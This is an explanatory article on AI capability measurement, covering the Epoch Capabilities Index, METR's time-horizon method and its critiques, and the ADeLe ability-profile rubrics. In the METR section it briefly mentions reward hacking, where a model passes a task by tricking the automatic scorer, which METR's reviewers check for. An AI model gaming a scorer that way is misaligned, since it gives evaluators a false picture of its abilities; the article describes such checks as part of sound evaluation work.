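If the noise is 10 percentage points when a model is expected to score 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A surprising result on a very noisy benchmark has less effect than the same result on a consistent one.

The software then produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible values appearing in more of the sets. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those capabilities.

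To compare two models, one can count the sets in which the first has the higher capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Checking only whether two intervals overlap would be a cruder comparison, because part of the uncertainty is about how hard the tests are. If two models took the same tests, that part moves both capability estimates up or down together.

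But the 72% figure depends on the statistical model's assumptions. It does not account for the possibility that Epoch AI chose unsuitable benchmarks, or that "more capable" has no single meaning when two AI models have different strengths.

Epoch AI rescales every set of scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty on the scale, but this doesn't mean Epoch AI knows more about them than about other models. Every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to these two.

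Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9% because the probability distribution it uses cannot produce a score of exactly 100%. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The exact cut-off could matter because, under the formula, a model expected to score 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 is 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99.9% is 69 points above it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, but its near-perfect scores then count as well.

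The new method made little difference for most models. Bogaart and colleagues report that it changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

### Current values and the trend

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it in November 2026. The table shows how the best scores have risen. The values for Astra and Fable 5.2 are from Bogaart and colleagues, and Epoch AI calculated the earlier ones before the Bayesian change.

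| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

These values can change after a model's release. Astra, for example, scored 166 in Lee's earlier comparison. Every new result goes into a fit of the whole table, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. Small differences also need care because the uncertainty can span several models. Before the change of method, GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval ran from 159 to 165, which included several competitors' scores.

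According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). The best models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data by date instead and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Both analyses show faster progress on the index, but this means capability is improving faster only if every point represents the same increase in capability.

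Fable 5.2 scores about seven points above the trend. A rise of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 would reach about 167 by November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how quickly training methods are improving. They studied three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in the same way at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the computing power used in training grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among the best models, better methods added about 0.297 units a year with computing power held constant. They therefore estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor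 of four, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20.

Few benchmarks can still separate the models at the top of the scale. The formula, with the difficulty and slope given earlier, predicts ARC-AGI scores of 99.3% for Astra and 99.8% for Fable 5.2. Even on WeirdML, which covers a wider range, it predicts 87% and 91%. Fable's five-point lead must therefore come mostly from harder tests. The difficulty of such tests is hardest to estimate when they are new, and Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overstates it because few models have done well on them yet.

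## How is capability expressed in hours of human work?

An hour of work is easier to understand than a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays people to do the same tasks it gives to AI models and records how long they take. It then works out the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, it is about three and a half hours by METR's January 2026 method.

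In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call this step "capability anchoring" because it ties an abstract ability scale to something outside the test. Anchoring to human work time also narrows the range of tasks that can be included. METR can use only tasks for which it has a human time, while Epoch AI can add any benchmark that has enough scores.

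### Timing the humans

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with written instructions and an automatic scorer that checks whether an attempt succeeded. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, while others, such as looking up a fact online, take a few minutes. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one task that takes about eight hours involves writing custom CUDA kernels (code that runs on graphics chips) for a program that handles trade executions, without breaking its existing functions.

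A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each. These do not make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

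METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. They get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This gives one slow person less influence on the result than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110.

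This procedure does not always produce a usable time. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successful attempts, or none it could rely on, and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

### From AI runs to a horizon

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, roughly a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the model succeeds only by tricking the scorer, and rescore them where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

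The data for one model are then a list of runs, each with a success or a failure and the human time for the task. How long the model itself took plays no part. METR fits a curve to the list using log-odds. If the chance of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39. The curve is

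log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

where α sets how capable the model is and β is the slope. Each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by β. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory again, except that METR does not estimate a task's difficulty from the failures of AI models. It uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, and so assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, by the same amount for every doubling.

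Suppose a model has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. The log-odds of success are 0 at 120 minutes, so α is 0.6 × log₂(120), or 4.14. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds have to rise to 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so the task has to be halved 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 times. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted chance of success |
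|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

GPT-5 was close to this example when it came out. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the same calculation as a single formula for any probability p:

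horizon at p = (50% horizon) × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In this version, β multiplies natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms, so the 0.6 in the example becomes 0.87. The answer is still 24 minutes.

People who want to rely on an AI system would often prefer to know its 99% horizon. The formula puts it at about 36 seconds in the example. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

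METR estimates the uncertainty in its horizons with a bootstrap. It randomly samples task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times gives a spread of horizons. The spread reflects chance in which tasks METR chose and how the attempts went, but not error in the human times, which the method treats as exact.

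### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour time horizon describe how much work a task is for a person. METR says they do not describe how long an AI agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, or run all night on a ten-minute task and still fail.

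An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day's work in any job. METR's human times are for people new to a project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who has worked with a company's code for two years might need far less than two hours on a task that METR would count as two hours. The tasks are mostly about software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

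METR says a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks means something between always solving half of them and having an even chance at each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This affects how much retrying helps after a failure. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, but retrying doesn't help with a task the model always fails. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

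### The first two versions

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model. Between those two models, the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months. If that continued, sometime between 2027 and 2031 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert a month.

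METR kept adding new models, and by the end of 2025 it was running short of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon a lot. Developers were also training their models on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems for commercial reasons, which could raise the models' horizons unintentionally and without the same improvement in other kinds of work.

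In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 times were estimates. The table gives the 50% horizons of some models in minutes for both versions, with the 95% interval for the new one.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Interval (1.1) |
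|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than an hour, although the model had not changed. Most changes of this kind came from the new tasks and from chance. METR had also switched testing software, so it ran some models on the old tasks with the new software to measure the effect. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are well within the intervals, but they show how much a horizon can move when nothing important has changed.

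The new version also changed the estimates of how fast horizons were growing. These are the doubling times in days:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The figures for the whole period agree partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. From 2023 on, progress looks about 20% faster in the new version, because among the retested models, the older ones got shorter horizons than before and the newer ones got longer horizons. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

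### Running out of tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week after the new version appeared. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly included in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. By early March she considered this much too low. She writes that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

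An interval like that is to be expected from a nearly saturated test. METR can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the curve beyond them depends on a few failures, and the data fit almost any horizon above a certain length. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

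Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. Four attempts at a 200-hour task would take 800 working hours, or 20 weeks of one person's time. Thirty such tasks would take about 12 years, not counting attempts by people who give up. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* discusses methods that need less human work, such as training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person. Many of the alternatives would not produce a figure in human hours. With those, METR might be able to tell whether AI was speeding up research tenfold, but not whether AI's time horizon was over 200 hours.

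Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure", which also refer to these capabilities. The update covers time horizons and another index, called MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that models did worse on new open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

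*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the problem with the 26 long tasks in version 1.1 now affects most of the collection.

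### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, using all 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of several smoothly joined pieces. The only restriction was that longer tasks could not become easier on average. All 26 models shared one curve, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI. In a more elaborate version, each task also had its own difficulty, which could be above or below the curve, and tasks from the same family could be unusually hard or easy together. This version also accounted for how repeated runs of a model on one task tend to have the same outcome.

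For most task lengths, the conversion was close to METR's straight line, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes a person much longer is only slightly harder for an AI model, so human time is a poor predictor of whether a given model will solve it.

A small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its time horizon. If a 15-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 4-minute one, a model that can just manage the 15-minute task is only slightly better than one that can just manage the 4-minute task, but its horizon is almost four times as long. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

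To check that overfitting had not produced the flat stretch, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group using curves fitted to the other four. They compared their two versions with a METR-style straight line that had one slope for all models, which METR had found to predict better than separate slopes. Both new versions had a better average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

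Horizons changed most for models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, including those of the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates were outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest models, so the flat stretch, where extra minutes meant little extra difficulty, has little effect on METR's conclusions about current AI. It does affect comparisons with 2023. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes is 61 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, but a good part of that factor comes from crossing the flat stretch.

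Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score, which they can convert into minutes or leave as it is. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, the unconverted scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

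The line may not stay straight beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks analysed. It could flatten again or become steeper at 100 hours, for example, and METR's formula would not show either change because it assumes a straight line.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may be based on a couple of people or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in November 2026 with this uncertainty included. The intervals around the time horizons became only 14% wider.

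Random errors in task times partly cancel out across tasks, but errors in the same direction on every task do not. If all of METR's times were off by as much as one person's working speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The human times could be off in either direction. METR ignores failed attempts, which probably makes its average too short, because people who fail are often those who would have needed longest. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. Whether the times are too short or too long therefore depends on whom one wants to compare the AI with.

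The doubling time is much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Under the formula, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles. The points on the chart all move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

Errors in METR's estimates of human task times can change the slope of the trend only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. Suppose the best horizon appears to have risen from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 16-hour tasks, the horizon actually rose to 8 hours and doubled about every 5.3 months.

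ErnestScribbler suggests one such error but could not test for it without more data from METR. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the times for hard tasks would be too short by comparison, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. Many of the times for long tasks are estimates, which raises a similar worry. If those estimates were systematically too high or too low, the horizons would be wrong for newer models but not for older ones.

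### Which growth curve?

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. METR's March 2025 paper compared an exponential fit with a straight line and a hyperbola, on which each doubling comes sooner than the last until the curve goes to infinity at a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off. It sees no sign of a slowdown, and the first half of such a curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

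That is a reasonable explanation, but it means the data cannot rule out a later levelling-off. Jonas Moss went further in a February 2026 LessWrong post, arguing that METR's data cannot distinguish between trajectories and that its 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

METR's doubling times give the first of these claims some support. They get shorter with later starting dates, from 196 days since 2019 to 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Growth might have sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and then settled at a new steady rate, or it might be speeding up continuously. The difference is hardly visible in past data but matters a great deal for forecasts. The table starts from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and applies each doubling time.

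| Doubling time | September 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 25 hours | 44 hours |
| 131 days | 36 hours | 83 hours |
| 89 days | 62 hours | 206 hours |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. This is closest to the middle row and well above the first, so the seven-year average looks too slow for the present. The comparison is not decisive, however, because all three September figures lie within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that METR originally gave Opus 4.6, and Astra's horizon comes from a different set of tasks.

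An 80% horizon depends on the slope as well as on the 50% horizon, and the slope is hard to estimate for a model that fails few tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR first reported 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 14, which implies a slope of about 0.37. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that slope gives an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, while a slope of 0.6 gives 2.4 hours. The choice of slope can therefore change an 80% horizon nearly threefold. That is well below Moss's factor of ten, but it still makes the 80% figures for the newest models the least trustworthy on METR's chart.

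The trend is much more certain than any single value in it because it covers such a long period. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 40 hours for Astra, a factor of 72,000, or about 16 doublings in seven and a half years. If Astra's horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the average doubling time changes from about 170 days to between 160 and 185. The conclusion that horizons on tasks like METR's have been doubling every few months therefore doesn't depend much on Astra's exact figure. But the horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is also about 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size in either figure could account for the whole difference.

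## How is a system measured on many abilities separately?

A time horizon or an index score describes how capable a model is overall, but it doesn't explain why the model fails a particular question. An ability profile keeps a system's scores on several abilities separate, so one can compare them with what a task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for building such profiles, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They first grade how much of each ability a question demands, then look for the level of demand at which a model starts to fail.

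### Eighteen rubrics

ADeLe has 18 scales, each with a rubric, or written grading guide. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the formal, natural, applied and social sciences.

The last two measure what makes a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions give more chances for a mistake than one, although the arithmetic is no harder. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared online or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised the answer. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% with four options.

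Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with a description and three sample questions for every level. The levels refer to difficulty for humans. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Formally, a question's level is the lowest L for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people would contain someone who answers correctly. (The paper assigns the highest such L, which must be an error because larger groups are always more likely to contain a solver.) Level 3 then covers questions that between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer.

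Zhou and colleagues treat a level 4 in logic as comparable with a level 4 in chemistry because every scale follows the same rule. But they derived the rule from education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the others without calibrating it on people. One of their examples suggests that the rule doesn't always hold. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The team suggests that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, and the rule implies that only one person in 1,000 could pass at that level. Most children pass the test by about age five. So a model that scores 4.5 for understanding minds and 4 for natural science is not necessarily better at the first.

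The team also designed the scales as ratio scales, so level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They interpret this to mean that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. However, in the S-shaped curves they fit, the log-odds fall by a fixed amount per level. For example, if the ability is 4 and the slope is 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4.

### Grading 16,108 questions

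The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from 2024 conference papers. A person needs 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 questions on one rubric. Grading all 16,108 questions on 18 rubrics would take one person 2,900 to 5,800 hours, so the team had GPT-4o grade them.

To check the grades, five of the authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. That standard is lenient, because by the usual formula two raters who differed by one level on every question would still score about 0.83. The five authors' average agreement before their discussions was also about 0.83. The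 authors sometimes lacked the expertise to grade the hardest questions, so the check is probably weakest at the top of each scale.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested and one of the two models that marked the answers. The team removed about 12% of the questions because the two markers did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict. But the results don't depend on using GPT-4o to grade demands. When DeepSeek-V3 graded them instead, it agreed with the human consensus nearly as well (0.83), and its grades predicted success about equally well.

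### From success curves to ability scores

To score a model on natural science, the team plots its share of correct answers at each level of natural-science demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand. Without this filter, a question with level 2 science may also need level 5 logic. For Llama-3.1-405B, the filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

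The ability score is the area under a falling S-shaped curve fitted to the model's success rate at each level. For most models, this score is almost the same as the level at which they have a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer somewhat more than half of the questions at level 4 and nearly all of those at level 1.

The score does not depend on the number of questions at each level. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected questions right. If each of the 699 questions at level 5 appeared 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its share correct at each level would stay the same, and so would its score of 4.3. The score also does not depend on which other models take the test, whereas a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

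An ability score depends on which demands occur together in the questions. A question at level 4 in both attention and logic counts towards both curves. Suppose a model can find any detail in a long text but cannot handle level 4 logic. If most of the level 4 attention questions also need level 4 logic, the model will fail them and get a low score for attention. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's supplement that their method depends on such correlations between demands. Most are low or moderate, but two exceed 0.8, and both involve abstraction (forming concepts and generalising from examples).

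Another reason scores above 5 are less reliable is that the battery has few questions at level 5, and the best models still answer many of them correctly, so the data don't show where these models would fail. To complete the curves, the team assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumed point half the total weight in the fit. A score of 6 or 7 therefore depends partly on this assumption.

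### One question and one model

One question in the battery is about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o graded its demands as follows:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | applied sciences (which include medicine) |
| 4 | natural sciences |
| 3 | verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
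| 1 | verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

Now take DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The supplement compares an ability with a demand using the item response formula, with a slope of 1 and the demand level as the difficulty. For three of the model's abilities, this gives:

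| Ability | Model's score | Question's demand | Chance if only this ability mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | 92% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 3 | 79% |
| Abstraction | 4.2 | 0 | 99% |

The model probably reasons well enough for this question, but the question also requires level 5 knowledge of applied science. If the model scored 3.5 on that knowledge, the formula would give it only an 18% chance of answering correctly. We would predict that it fails, most likely because it lacks specialist knowledge, and better reasoning would hardly improve its chance.

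The same comparison works for whole benchmarks. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning, level 1 in logic and no abstraction, all far below this model's scores, and the model gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demands levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model gets 13.3%. The model scores 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, slightly below its 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, although GPQA requires less reasoning. Based on the profiles, the lower score is due to GPQA's high demands on knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

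### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues used the grades to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its demands on that ability averaged at least level 2 and had a standard deviation of at least one level. They called it specific if its average demand on each ability it did not claim to measure was below level 2. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific.

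| Benchmark | Claimed to measure | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| OmniMath | olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | logic, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |
| MedCalcBench | medical calculation | attention |
| Civil Service Examination | logical reasoning | applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | reasoning about time | everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | applied sciences |

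A few of these failures are less serious than they seem. A benchmark made up entirely of level 4 logic questions would fail the sensitivity test because its levels don't vary, but it would still measure logic. It couldn't distinguish between models that were all much weaker or all much stronger than level 4. The Civil Service Examination's failure is more serious, because a model could do badly on it due to gaps in its knowledge, and its developers might wrongly conclude that it reasons poorly.

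Grading the questions can also reduce the number needed for a test. Zhou and colleagues got similar profiles after removing near-duplicates, which cut the battery to 6,179 questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of larger benchmarks.

### How the profiles differ

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and ranged from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84% correctly. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales, and small models trained to imitate larger ones scored lower. Reasoning models did better in logic and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also in identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed these gains.

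The result for understanding other minds is the least certain. Zhou and colleagues (2025) caution in an earlier version of the paper that it is based on only about 300 questions. If many of those questions also need logic, better logic could explain some of the gain.

The profiles also suggest that increasing a model's size brings diminishing returns. Llama-3.1-405B has more than four times as many parameters as the 90-billion-parameter Llama, but scored only slightly higher on nearly every scale. Saturation is a less likely explanation because the ability scores have no ceiling at 100%. However, there were few level 5 questions, so small differences between the highest scores are uncertain.

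### Predicting success on new questions

If the demand levels capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, the team trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 demands and unguessability. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the full text of the questions.

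Their main measure was AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages across the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones:

| Predicting success on | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summary |
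|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Entirely new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions from the demand levels are no more accurate than those from the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they are more accurate on new material. They also take much less computation once someone has graded the questions. Training took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama. The predicted chances of success were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap was about 4 percentage points for the demand levels and 11 to 12 for the alternatives.

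Reasoning models were harder to predict. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand levels fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough that the strongest models fail them. Models released since then are stronger still. The 2025 version proposes a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions graded 5+ on the first, which would extend the scales without changing the old grades.

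Much of the predictive power comes from measures that have little to do with abilities. The random forest reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks using only atypicality, volume and unguessability. It did almost as well on new benchmarks with six measures (0.74) as with all 19 (0.75). The team keeps the full set because different measures mattered for different families of models, and future models may differ in other ways.

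The random forest learns directly from the demands and the model's right and wrong answers, without using the ability scores, so its success is evidence for the rubrics more than for the profiles. A more direct test of the profiles uses the formula from the 58-year-old man's question. The team calculated a chance for each of the 18 abilities, added a term for guessing, and combined the results in an average that gives extra weight to low values. This reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the same battery that produced the ability scores. Comparing abilities with demands is therefore informative, but it loses some of what the random forest can learn. The same approach reached only 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals used in education.

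### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

ADeLe defines its levels by how many people could answer a question, but nobody gave the questions to a representative sample of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems directly with such a sample. Its framework also specifies the abilities that a general system should have, which Google DeepMind's earlier levels of AGI did not.

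The framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

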